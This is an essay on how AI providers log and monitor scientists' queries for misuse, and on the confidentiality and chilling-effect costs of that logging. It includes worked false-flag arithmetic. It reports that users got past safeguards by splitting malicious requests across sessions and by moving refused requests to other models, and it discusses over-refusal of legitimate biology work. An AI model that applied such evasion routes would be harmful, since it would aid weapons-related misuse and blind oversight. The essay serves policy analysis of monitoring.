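# Logging scientists' queries to AI tools: misuse monitoring, confidentiality and chilling effects

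## What a query log is and who can read it

A query log is a stored record of what a user sent to an AI tool and what the tool answered, usually with the user's account and the time attached. Providers, the companies that run these tools, keep query logs to monitor for misuse, to diagnose faults, and to let users reopen old conversations. Misuse monitoring is the automated or human examination of queries and answers for signs of serious harm, such as an attempt to build a biological weapon. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), several companies added safeguards to their new models in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

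Scientists use the same tools and enter unpublished results, ideas that may be worth a patent, and ordinary professional questions about viruses and toxins.

### One question, from account to deletion

Suppose a virologist finds that an influenza strain she isolated from poultry grows unusually well in mammalian cells. She asks a hosted AI tool (one that runs on the provider's computers, not her own) which mutations might be responsible. Details differ between providers, but her query is broadly handled as follows.

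When she signs in, her account links everything she does next to an email address, often to a payment card and sometimes to a university. It also determines which contract applies. Springer Nature and Chinese partners surveyed more than 10,400 researchers for a white paper in July 2026. 冯 (2026) reported in *青年科学家引领“AI先行”科研发现* that general-purpose AI models made up 75.9% of the tools respondents named. *AIはバイオ研究者の生き方をどう変えるか*, a Japanese series on AI and biologists, gives the breakdown of who pays for a researcher's main tool: 45.4% used it free, 41.3% paid for it themselves, and only 11.1% had an institution that paid. Most of these people presumably work under standard consumer terms that no university has negotiated.

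The virologist types her question and attaches a spreadsheet of sequencing data. Encryption protects the message in transit, but the provider's servers ordinarily have to decrypt it before the model can process it. The tool usually sends the model the earlier conversation and the attached file along with the new question.

A classifier, a program trained to score text for signs of a particular kind of harm, may then examine the prompt, the answer or both. A high score can stop the exchange. Blocking needs no lasting record, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate measures. If nothing stops the exchange, the answer appears on the scientist's screen and the provider stores a record. The record typically includes the text, the account, the time, any files, and any tool calls, which are the model's requests to other software, such as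 to search the web or run code.

The classifier's score may also produce a flag, which marks an exchange or an account as possible misuse. The virologist is a likely candidate for a flag because her question concerns host range, the set of species that a virus can infect. This is a standard case of dual-use research, which is legitimate research whose results or methods could also cause serious harm in the wrong hands. Because her use is legitimate, the flag would be a false positive. Interviews for the *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), suggest that model safeguards often restrict benevolent use of AI agents in computational biology. Such interviews show that the problem is reported but don't measure how often it occurs.

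Some flags go to a human reviewer, who may be an employee or a contractor. The reviewer reads the text and decides whether to dismiss the flag, warn the user, suspend the account or, in serious cases, contact the authorities. The reviewer can see the exchange and perhaps the account's history, but normally not the laboratory's biosafety approval, which would explain the question at once.

The provider deletes the log when the retention period ends. That period varies considerably between products, providers often keep flagged exchanges longer, and a court order can suspend deletion. When a user deletes a conversation, it disappears from her view immediately, but the provider may keep its copy for some time.

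### Storing, analysing, training and disclosing

A scientist who asks whether a tool is "private" could be asking about four things the provider might do with their text. It might store the text after answering. It might analyse the text for misuse, using software or human reviewers. It might train on the text, which means using it to adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. It might also disclose the text to outsiders, such as research partners, litigants or the police. Providers make separate promises about each of these, and a promise about one does not cover the others.

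OpenAI's research on its own scientific users shows that a company can store and classify messages without training on them or having its researchers read them. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers. By default, OpenAI does not train on the data that participants share through that programme, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026). It still stored the messages and could run classifiers over them to sort them by research activity. The research team saw only the resulting categories, not the messages or ChatGPT's answers. The study was economic research, but the same system can be used to monitor misuse. 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, reported that keeping people away from the text protected the scientists' privacy but left nobody able to check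 the sorting by hand. Sorting errors matter more in misuse monitoring, where they affect an individual's account, than in an economics paper, where they make a percentage less accurate.

Elsewhere, people do read users' prompts, for reasons unrelated to misuse. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), which draws on leaked internal documents and real prompts, reported that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that the chats could include sensitive personal information. Someone may therefore read a user's chats even if none has ever been flagged. The reviewers see anonymised chats, but OpenAI acknowledges that some sensitive information may remain visible, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026). The information that remains may be what matters to a scientist, because de-identification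 removes names and account details but can leave content that points to a person or group. If only two laboratories work on a certain mutant enzyme, a prompt about that enzyme probably came from one of them.

Disclosure also comes in degrees. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed studies of Claude, the company's AI model. Anthropic ran the data collection and gave the groups aggregate usage data. The Project Lily reviewers, by contrast, are outside contractors who read the chats themselves. Whether a user would count them as outsiders is partly a legal question. In *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, Constantin (2026) noted a 2025 ruling by Europe's top court that the company collecting the data has the duty to tell users.

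A scientist who hears that a provider "does not train on your data" has learned nothing about how long the provider keeps the data or who may open it. Zero data retention (ZDR) is a contract term under which the provider does not store prompts and answers after processing them, apart from stated exceptions. Under ZDR, a classifier can still examine a prompt during processing. Deleting a log does not undo any training that has already used it.

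### Chats, agents and biological AI tools

A laboratory that has never adopted a chatbot may still send text to AI services without meaning to, through software such as Grammarly and Adobe Acrobat. The digital-rights group EFF notes in *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools* that Grammarly, a grammar checker that slowly became an AI-first tool, collects and stores much of what people type while using it. Adobe Acrobat, once a plain PDF reader, now has AI features through which users may inadvertently send private documents to cloud services.

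An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps by opening files, running code and calling other programs. Its log can hold much more than a chat log, which records what the scientist chose to type or attach. It can include whatever the agent had to open during the task, such as raw data, file names, failed analyses and error messages. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes an app meant for all stages of research, with more than 60 preconfigured skills and connectors. The app keeps an auditable history of how it made each output so that scientists can validate and reproduce their results. It can run on a laboratory's own machine, but the Claude model behind it runs on remote servers, and any data the model has to reason about must be sent there.

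Usage figures support this. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) drew on about 207,000 research sessions. Data analysis made up 33.7% of the sessions in Claude and 48.1% of those in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Researchers share data more often when they give work to an agent.

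A biological AI tool is a model trained on biological data, for example to predict or design proteins. AlphaFold, the best known, predicts the shape a protein folds into from the sequence of its building blocks. A general chatbot, by contrast, takes ordinary language and can discuss any subject. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, compared 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models against an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models from many disciplines. They found that scientists use language models for general analysis, coding and manuscripts, and specialised models for predictions, data generation and classification within a field.

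Universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented biological models, as Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* shows, whereas well-funded companies dominate the most advanced language models. A biologist who downloads a protein model and runs it on her own computer leaves no query log with any provider. But coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can now run biological design tools from a researcher's plain-language instructions, as NTI describes. If she uses an agent to run the protein model, the agent's provider may log her sequence even if the protein model keeps no records.

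### How much scientific work passes through these tools

Counts of scientists who admit to using AI are low. In *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*, a data note for the research group Epoch AI, Abrishami found that 17% of biology preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledge using a large language model (LLM), the type of model behind chatbots. Nearly the same share acknowledge specialised tools such as AlphaFold. In mathematics, the share of preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*.

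Such counts depend on whether researchers disclose their AI use as well as on how much they use it. Researchers at Peking University examined more than 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 disclosed using AI writing tools. That is about one in 40 of the papers they suspected of using such tools, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026).

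Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, avoided the problem by looking at vocabulary. They started from 379 words that became markedly more common after chatbots arrived. For each word, let *q* be the share of papers that now contain it and *p* the share that would contain it without LLMs, extrapolated from the 2018 to 2022 trend. The share of papers written with some LLM help is then at least (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*). The true share equals this value if every LLM-assisted paper contains the word and is higher if some do not. The word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025 against an expected 33%, so at least 17/67, or about 25%, of the abstracts had LLM help. Counting groups of words together raises this lower bound. With the best group, the estimate for full open-access biomedical papers in December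 2025 was 89%.

The method depends on the extrapolation, so 89% is too high if people have started to copy chatbots' style in their own writing, and too low if they have learned to avoid the telltale words. The figure also covers any assistance, down to light editing of one section. Even light editing matters for logging, because an author who sends a manuscript for polishing is sharing unpublished work with a provider, unless the model runs locally. In 2025 as a whole, the estimate was 37% for countries where most people are native English speakers and 72% for the rest, so any harm from logging probably falls more on scientists who write in a second language.

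Scientists use AI for more than writing. Nearly half of the 600 or more scientists Codreanu and colleagues surveyed use it every day. In OpenAI's study, 68% of the scientists had used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas. 智东西 reports that the scientist supplied a specific question in about 35% of the messages on ideas and an existing idea to improve in another 36%, so about seven in ten of these messages contained something the scientist had thought of first. The participants had signed up for an AI programme and will be keener on AI than most of their colleagues.

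### What is in dispute

Such material carries confidentiality obligations and intellectual property rights. Confidentiality limits who may see or use information that one party has entrusted to another. It binds a referee who receives a rival's manuscript from a journal. More than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study used AI to assess manuscripts, 许 reported, although many journals restrict or forbid its use in peer review. Intellectual property rights are legal rights over inventions, writings and similar creations. A chemist who pastes the structure of a new compound into a chatbot before filing for a patent has put information that may be patentable on someone else's server.

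A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful, legitimate activity because they fear that someone is watching and may misjudge or punish it. A postdoctoral researcher on a temporary visa might decide not to ask how a certain toxin enters nerve cells because she cannot tell how being flagged would affect her account or career. Her decision leaves no trace in the log, so this harm is much harder to measure than the harm from a leaked manuscript.

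Scientists have their own reasons to want records of AI use, which are not a burden in themselves. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, argues that researchers should keep a short record, while they work, of the choices that AI shaped, so that others can check those choices. The researcher would write that record and decide what to include. A query log is far more complete, and a company holds it, partly to catch the rare user who means harm. The dispute is over which of these records should exist, who should hold them and for how long, and whether the protection they give justifies the burden on legitimate research.

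## What logs can detect that checking single requests cannot

A provider could check each request as it arrives and keep nothing. To justify keeping logs as well, it has to show that some misuse is visible only across many requests, sessions or accounts, that detecting this misuse requires stored data, and that the possible harm is great enough to warrant storing everyone's text.

### Patterns and storage

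Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, asks whether it is safe to tell a user which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs to know this, and so might someone who wants a virus to escape immunity. The wording does not show which of them is asking. Wybitul adds that a person can pursue a harmful goal through a series of questions that are each as ordinary as this one. A classifier that checks each question separately could pass all of them without misjudging any.

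The clearest examples come from outside biology. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a buyer in Russia who used Claude to obtain goods with both civilian and military uses while hiding who would receive them. Each request, whether for a price quote, a tender document or a supplier search, looked mundane. The same report covers a network of dating apps on which more than 4,700 invented personas, run by Claude, talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. No single exchange revealed the fraud, because the instructions given to the model read like those of an ordinary role-play service. In a third case, Claude refused nine out of ten of a malware developer's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work across smaller sessions.

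Whether finding these patterns requires stored data depends on where they occur. A classifier often needs no log to find a pattern within one conversation, because the tool sends the earlier messages along with each new one. Finding a pattern across sessions and accounts requires keeping some information from the earlier exchanges. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that analysing each interaction separately and discarding it at once is not enough. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives the same reason for keeping exchanges with the company's most capable models for 30 days.

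A system needs some record of earlier requests to compare them with new ones. A running risk score or a short summary might be enough in place of the full text, and someone other than the provider could hold the record.

### How large the harm could be

The main concern is biology, where a single successful misuse could cause a pandemic. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI official as saying that even one failure in 100,000 would not be good enough and that the company needed "near perfection". The Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, says the most immediate risk is that language models and open-source biological tools lower barriers by helping people search the literature, reason through protocols and fix problems.

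In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured how much language models help novices solve difficult biology problems. Participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They worked on eight sets of problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between using several leading language models and using only the internet, while 47 with scientific training and programming experience each worked in one condition. Participants with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four task sets with expert scores, they also beat experts who worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question. When asked about safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting the dual-use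 information they needed.

That last figure suggests that the refusals of mid-2025 did little to stop a patient novice. The study is weaker evidence about weapons, because every task was done on paper or on a computer, and someone who can answer questions about growing a virus may still fail to grow one.

Query logs can reduce only the risks that pass through a hosted AI tool. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, an earlier piece for the research organisation GovAI, Halstead estimated that thousands of people could already make viruses from scratch without AI tools.

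### The cases providers have published

Until recently the published cases were about crime, espionage and politics. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes ten cases, covering social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or access), covert influence operations and cyber threats. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are about scams, the targeting of individuals and influence operations, and none is about biology. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only those with enough detail to study.

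Anthropic's September 2026 report was, as far as the company knows, the first in which a private company published evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons. Five of the report's more than 40 cases concern biology.

| Research | What the automated check did | What the investigation found | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the chikungunya virus affecting its spread and its evasion of immunity | Blocked the requests, which were for help with a grant application | A platform serving dozens of life scientists, some with military links, in countries where Anthropic offers no service | Banned the accounts and informed authorities and other AI companies; the operator was back within days |
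| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Kept the work off all but the weakest models | Thousands of messages over several weeks, mostly on study design and data analysis | Banned the user |
| Genes that help orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, to disable immune defences | Let the work through | An account resold to more than a dozen customers, one of whom drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Banned the account |
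| Design of venom-derived molecules, mainly for painkillers and other drugs | Let most of it through | State support, and designs that could also serve to make paralytic agents | Banned the account for access from an unsupported region |
| Computer redesign of toxins under a national research programme | Let most of it through | Instructions to keep the toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports | Banned the account for access from an unsupported region |

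The chikungunya case is weaker evidence for monitoring patterns across requests, because it began when a classifier blocked a single request. The wider investigation then identified the platform behind that request and the other researchers using it. The orthopoxvirus and toxin cases are stronger evidence. The classifier targeted known weapons within reach of novices, but these cases involved expert work on subjects with obvious medical uses, so only the surrounding facts made it look suspicious. A provider could record several of those facts, such as a disguised location or an account shared by strangers, without storing the text of anyone's questions.

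None of the five cases has been shown to be an attempt to build a weapon. Anthropic says the people involved are working scientists and does not claim that they meant harm. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told the *New York Times* that it did not know whether the chikungunya work "was meant to be weaponised". Andrew Weber, a former US defence official who reviewed the report before publication, went well beyond what Anthropic claims to know when he called the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers". The company chose to be cautious because missing a real case could do so much harm.

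In a wider search, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential. Anthropic had chosen this group because it was suspicious, so the share of ordinary science among all users must be far higher.

According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of July 2026, hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons since the previous summer. OpenAI suspended the accounts but reported none of them to the authorities, and the law did not require it to. These users apparently asked outright, so a check of single requests could have caught them.

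### What the reports cannot show

Providers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic presents its September cases as the most notable and novel ones, and OpenAI has called a set of its own a "limited snapshot". Published successes can't show how often monitoring fails. In its September report, Anthropic does admit to some lapses. In one surveillance case, Claude helped over many sessions before anyone intervened, even though Anthropic held the records.

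These reports also omit the number of false positives (legitimate users whom the system flagged), how many of those users lost their accounts, and how many got them back. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* acknowledges that automated systems can pick up signals of concern "without fully capturing intent or nuance", and says that users can appeal. Publishing the number of successful appeals would be a useful start.

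The reports also cannot show what would have happened without logs. Anthropic's investigators draw on detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources, according to the company's *Threat Intelligence*. An outside research group's tip led to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and a tip from OpenAI led to a network in Kenya. In both cases, the logs confirmed and extended what others had already found. Each provider also sees only part of the activity. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that the people OpenAI caught increasingly appeared to be using several companies' models.

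### Why most flags are false

There are no published error rates, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a provider handles 10 million exchanges, of which 10 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious exchanges and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones.

- True flags: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5, so 9 or 10.
- False flags: 9,999,990 × 0.001, or about 10,000.

Only about one flag in 1,050 is genuine. If reviewers spend five minutes on each flag, they need more than 800 hours to find nine or ten malicious exchanges. Making the classifier more sensitive hardly helps, because even perfect detection would add an average of only half a genuine flag. For half the flags to be genuine, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

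This arithmetic shows a benefit of logs as well as a risk. Suppose a second check looks at the account's history, again catches 95% of real cases, and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones. The 10,000 false flags shrink to 100 and nine true ones remain, so about one flag in twelve is genuine, and a human reviewer could handle the total. But the 1% figure depends on innocent users' histories usually looking innocent. The virologist who asked about influenza mutations has asked about them many times before, so the second check may well repeat the first one's error.

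False flags also affect some users more than others. Wybitul estimates that about 0.85% of queries to a general AI model concern pathogen biology, which would be 85,000 exchanges in the example. If all 10,000 false flags fell among them, about 12% of those exchanges would be wrongly flagged and no others would be, yet the provider could still truthfully report an average of 0.1%. Real classifiers may be less accurate than the example assumes, since Wybitul estimates that existing ones wrongly refuse about 0.5% of queries.

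If a biologist asks 200 sensitive questions a year, each with a 1% chance of a false flag, the expected number of false flags is two a year. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance would still be 18%.

These errors are probably not independent. A classifier that wrongly flags one question about a toxin will tend to flag the next one too, since both come from the same research programme and use the same words. In the extreme case, an average rate of 1% could mean that one biologist in a hundred works on a subject that always triggers a flag. That person would collect 200 flags a year and the other 99 would get none, so the chance that a randomly chosen biologist is ever flagged would be 1%, rather than the 87% expected if errors were independent. The true pattern presumably lies between these two cases. A provider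 might also watch an account more closely after its first flag, which would make further flags more likely.

Users' complaints contain hints of such clustering. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a diabetes researcher wrote that the model paused for an extra check on every turn of the conversation and occasionally blocked harmless requests. One angry post is weak evidence, and an extra check is not necessarily a flag, but a user affected by correlated errors would see this kind of pattern.

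### Recording instead of refusing

Logs might spare scientists some refusals, because a provider that keeps records can answer a doubtful request, review it later, and suspend the account if a worrying pattern develops. Without records, the provider can act only when the request arrives, so it has reason to refuse anything doubtful. Wybitul proposes a graduated system along these lines. If an answer falls into a restricted category with high confidence, the system refuses unless the user has the right credentials, such as a biosafety certificate. If the classification is uncertain, the system can produce the answer but log more and review the text before releasing it. Wybitul concedes that tying real identities to requests creates a risk of surveillance and leaks.

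Logging can replace refusal only where a single answer does little harm, because an answer can't be taken back and suspending a user who already has complete instructions achieves little. OpenAI's case illustrates the risk of refusing too rarely. The Decoder reports that executives told staff the models should not refuse too often, for fear of blocking health researchers. Some users who asked about weapons and poisons received step-by-step guides that, according to employees, high-school biology students could have followed.

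There is also little sign so far that scientists get fewer refusals in return for being logged. Fable 5 was the first model for which Anthropic required data retention, but it had stronger restrictions on dual-use biology than earlier models. When Anthropic later offered to let business customers hold the logs themselves, it said this would not change the model's behaviour. Anthropic does argue that it needs both data retention and checks on users' identity and institution to offer advanced biological abilities safely, so without logs it might have refused more or released less. Yet it now lets some organisations use Fable under zero data retention, which suggests that stored text is not always necessary.

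The bargain would be more convincing if it were explicit, with verified researchers accepting logging in return for answers that others are refused. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* outlines a similar arrangement, in which qualified institutions get trusted access alongside monitoring and investigation of abuse. The claim that logging reduces refusals is plausible, but it will remain untested until a provider publishes refusal rates with and without logging.

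### Users who can go elsewhere

A determined user can avoid the provider's logs by running an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and use on their own machine. The objection is that logging therefore catches careless users and burdens honest ones but misses the most dangerous people.

The objection is strong for specialised biology. Halstead found that the vast majority of cutting-edge biological tools were open source, and that users could remove their safeguards easily and cheaply. Some developers try to make such tools safer by leaving dangerous data out of training. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI coding agents can now retrain a model to recover some of what its developers left out. But if the coding agent is hosted, its provider may have a log of the retraining.

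For general models the evidence is more mixed. A military researcher in China had a self-hosted model on an internal network but continued to use Claude alongside it. The chikungunya platform sent requests that Claude refused to a competitor's model but continued to use Claude for other work. People who take trouble to reach a hosted model when they have alternatives presumably think it is better, so pushing them towards weaker models has some value. Classifiers, rather than logs, confined the bird flu researcher's work to Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic judged that the researcher got limited help. The advantage of hosted models will shrink as open-weight models improve. The models that helped the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study date from mid-2025, and logging will not stop novices from getting the same help once an open-weight model can provide it.

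### Investigation and deterrence

Logs also help investigators after something has gone wrong, even if nobody spotted a pattern in advance. If the police, another company or a blocked request points to an account, stored exchanges let investigators work out what the person learned, which other accounts are connected and whether the project went further. In the chikungunya case, later exchanges about editing research outputs led Anthropic to infer that the work had gone beyond a funding proposal. Investigators can also use the findings to improve the classifiers.

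For this purpose the provider has to store text but need not analyse all of it continually. Staff could leave the logs closed until they had an outside reason to open one, which would spare most scientists the false flags in the example above. The retention period then matters a great deal, because a tip that arrives after deletion is of little use. Investigation should also worry researchers, because Anthropic counts users' inadvertent disclosure of secrets with "valuable defensive information" as a benefit, and the company decides which secrets those are, not the scientist.

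Logs can also deter misuse, even if nobody reads them, because a person who expects a record to lead back to them may never make the attempt. Wybitul suggests that a simple identity check, costing under two dollars per user, would mainly give investigators a trail and discourage abuse. Deterrence requires that the provider tell users about the logs and that users believe their accounts identify them.

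No one knows how many people logs have deterred, since the published reports cover only those who went ahead. The effect on determined groups seems weak. For example, the operator of the chikungunya platform was using new identities within weeks of the ban. Deterrence should work best on people who use their own names and have careers to lose, as most working scientists do.

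## Why being recorded might change what scientists ask

When logging deters a working scientist from asking a question, that scientist usually meant no harm. Lawyers have worried about this kind of mistake since the 1950s, mostly in free speech cases. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court considered an Alabama libel law that made critics of officials guarantee the truth of every factual claim. The Court reasoned that people with true criticisms would keep quiet because they doubted they could prove them in court or feared the expense of trying. A biologist with a legitimate question about a toxin is in a similar position if she doubts she could prove her good faith to a stranger reviewing her account.

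US constitutional law is concerned with deterrence by the state, so Youn (2013) defines a First Amendment chilling effect as an indirect effect of governmental action. A company's query log would not normally meet that definition, but much of the reasoning about why people hold back still applies.

### Four theories

*Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (Schauer, 1978) gave what became the standard account of chilling effects. Because courts make mistakes, a rational person who knows that her conduct is lawful must still allow for the chance that a court will rule against her, and for the cost of defending herself even if she wins. If the risk is large enough, she gives up the lawful act. Schauer called this "invidious" chilling, to distinguish it from the "benign" deterrence of acts that the law is meant to stop.

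Like a court, a misuse classifier makes errors, and it applies rules that the user cannot see. Schauer counts the loss of a government benefit as a punishment, which could include losing a public research grant.

The privacy scholar Daniel Solove argued in articles of 2006 and 2007 that a record can be harmful even if it never leads to an accusation. Collecting information creates a risk of later harm, he wrote, because someone may disclose it, steal it or use it in a way the person never expected. A scientist who fears that an unpublished result will leak has this kind of worry, and even a classifier that never made a mistake would not relieve it. Solove compared the wider effect to pollution, since many records together create a climate in which people feel powerless against the institutions that hold them. His model was Joseph K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who cannot find out what is in the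 file about him. *Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022) examines Solove's articles at length.

In *Intellectual Privacy* (2008), Richards was concerned with unfinished thought, and he extended protection from freedom of thought to private spaces, reading and confidential communication. A chatbot involves several of these at once, because the user reads, writes and thinks aloud in the same window. In *The Dangers of Surveillance* (2013), he warned that people who are watched while making up their minds may avoid experimenting with "new, controversial, or deviant ideas". He had political and social questions in mind, but a half-formed hypothesis seems at least as easy to abandon as a half-formed political opinion.

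Richards also treated government and corporate surveillance as parts of one problem, which fits query logs because a company keeps them and a court can demand them. *Addressing the Harm of Total Surveillance* replies that intellectual privacy is too narrow a principle for policy, and recommends limiting any technology capable of broad, indiscriminate surveillance. That view would apply equally to a query that contained an idea and one that contained only a spreadsheet.

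Penney thinks Schauer and Solove both rely too much on the assumption that people weigh risks before acting. He cites research in which the deterrent effect of legal penalties was "modest to negligible", and points out that people often don't know the law. In his view, people who are unsure how to behave do what they think others would do, and a chilling effect is this kind of conformity.

One of his main pieces of evidence is a 1930s experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif. Sherif put people in a dark room and asked how far a point of light had moved. The light was stationary but appeared to move in the dark. People tested alone gave widely varying answers. When they answered aloud in groups of three, they converged on a shared estimate, and they kept to it when Sherif later tested them alone. By the same reasoning, a doctoral student who is unsure whether it is acceptable to ask a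 chatbot about a toxin will look to the rest of her laboratory. If nobody else seems to do it, she asks something more ordinary, even without a particular penalty in mind. Kaminski and Witnov (2015), in *The Conforming Effect*, add that people under surveillance conform to group norms even when they don't realize it, so the student might sincerely say that the log had no effect on her.

Penney's case against rational calculation is probably weaker for scientists than for the general public. Much of the research he cites is about potential criminals and laws that few people have read, whereas the head of a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens knows many of the rules and what she would lose by breaking them. He also cites "watching eye" experiments, in which a picture of eyes is supposed to make people behave better, but he acknowledges that two meta-analyses found it did not make them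 more generous.

He also accepts that deterrence plays a part when a threat is personal. He expects a general law to chill people least, surveillance more, and a threat addressed to one individual most. If he is right, a sentence about logging in the terms of service might do very little to change what scientists ask, while a warning on a scientist's own screen could change it a lot.

The theories overlap, but they differ on which questions scientists would stop asking first and what would lead scientists to ask them again. None of the theories was written about scientists' AI queries, so the table applies them to a new case.

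| Reason for holding back | Questions that would go first | What would bring them back |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of a mistaken accusation | Legitimate questions that resemble misuse | Fewer false positives, clear rules and quick appeals |
| Fear of what will happen to the record | Questions containing unpublished material, however harmless the subject | Short retention, few readers and limits on reuse |
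| Lack of a private place to think | Speculative or unpopular questions | A tool that keeps no record |
| Conformity | Questions that colleagues do not seem to ask | Respected colleagues who ask them openly |

### When a question is worth asking

The fears of accusation and of leaks fit into a simple decision rule. A scientist asks her question if

*V* > *p* × *C* + *L*

Here *V* is how much more the answer is worth to her than what she could find out in some other way. The probability *p* is her estimate of the chance of being flagged, and *C* is the average harm to her if she is. *L* is the expected harm from a leak, which is the chance of a leak multiplied by the harm it would do.

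In an example with invented figures, an answer to the virologist's influenza question would save her two hours, worth $100. She puts the chance of a false flag at 1%. If she is flagged, she thinks there is a 9% chance that her account is suspended, costing her $2,000 in lost work, and a 1% chance that her funder hears of it and she loses a $500,000 grant. Otherwise the flag costs her nothing. She puts the chance of a leak at one in 100,000 and the damage from one at $200,000.

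- Cost of a flag: 0.09 × $2,000 + 0.01 × $500,000 = $5,180
- Expected cost of flags per question: 0.01 × $5,180 = $51.80
- Expected cost of a leak: $200,000 / 100,000 = $2
- Total: $53.80

The answer is worth more than that, so she asks. But $50 of the $53.80 comes from the grant, which she has a one in 10,000 chance of losing. If she thought that 5% of flags would lose her the grant, instead of 1%, the total would rise to $253.80 and she would not ask. The break-even point is about 1.9%, and she has no good way of telling which side of it the true figure is on, because providers don't publish what happens to legitimate users after a flag. The same reasoning applies to a researcher in a defence laboratory who could lose a security clearance (the government's permission to see secret information) and therefore the job.

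If fewer false positives cut the chance of a flag to 0.1%, the total would be only $27.18 even under her more pessimistic assumption about the grant, and she would ask the question.

Low-value questions are the most likely to go unasked. One that saved her ten minutes, worth about $8, would fail the test even on the original figures. Many exploratory questions are like this, worth little on average although a few turn out to matter. The test also includes only the benefit to her, so she could sensibly decide not to ask a question whose answer would have helped other people develop a vaccine.

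Averages understate the problem for anyone who couldn't recover from the worst outcome. If the virologist asked 200 such questions a year, she would gain $20,000 at an expected cost of $10,760, but she would run about a one in 50 chance of losing the grant. A university with hundreds of grants could accept that risk, while a researcher whose position depends on one grant might not.

Her estimates will also change with what she hears. In *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, Penney (2017) found signs of chilling among people who had not received legal threats themselves but knew someone who had. One story about a suspended colleague could raise *p* for a whole department, even if the classifier had not changed.

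The rule is less useful for the other two theories. Richards was concerned with scientists who have barely formed a question and so can't put a value on its answer, and a scientist who copies her colleagues doesn't make that calculation.

### What scientists might do instead

If a scientist decides not to ask a chatbot a question, the loss to science is the difference between the chatbot's answer and the next best source. For the virologist, that means two hours in the library, but it could be much more for someone with poor access to journals or weak English.

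A scientist who knows her queries are recorded may ask vaguer questions. Norton (2025), in *Fear and Free Speech*, observes that speakers who fear punishment by the government often express themselves differently as well as less. A virologist might leave out the strain's name, or ask about "a respiratory virus" when she means avian influenza. The answer will be less useful, and she may not realise how much less. Vagueness can also make her look suspicious, because it removes the context that would have shown a reviewer that her work was legitimate. In one of the cases Anthropic published, the work looked suspicious partly because of instructions to keep protein names vague in progress reports.

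Moving to another tool need not harm research. Some web users turned to the search engine DuckDuckGo after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance in 2013, and a scientist might similarly download an open-weight model. If that model is good enough, she gets her answer and keeps her data to herself. If it is worse, or takes a week to set up, her research suffers. Either way, the original provider can no longer see her queries, so its monitoring covers less of the field.

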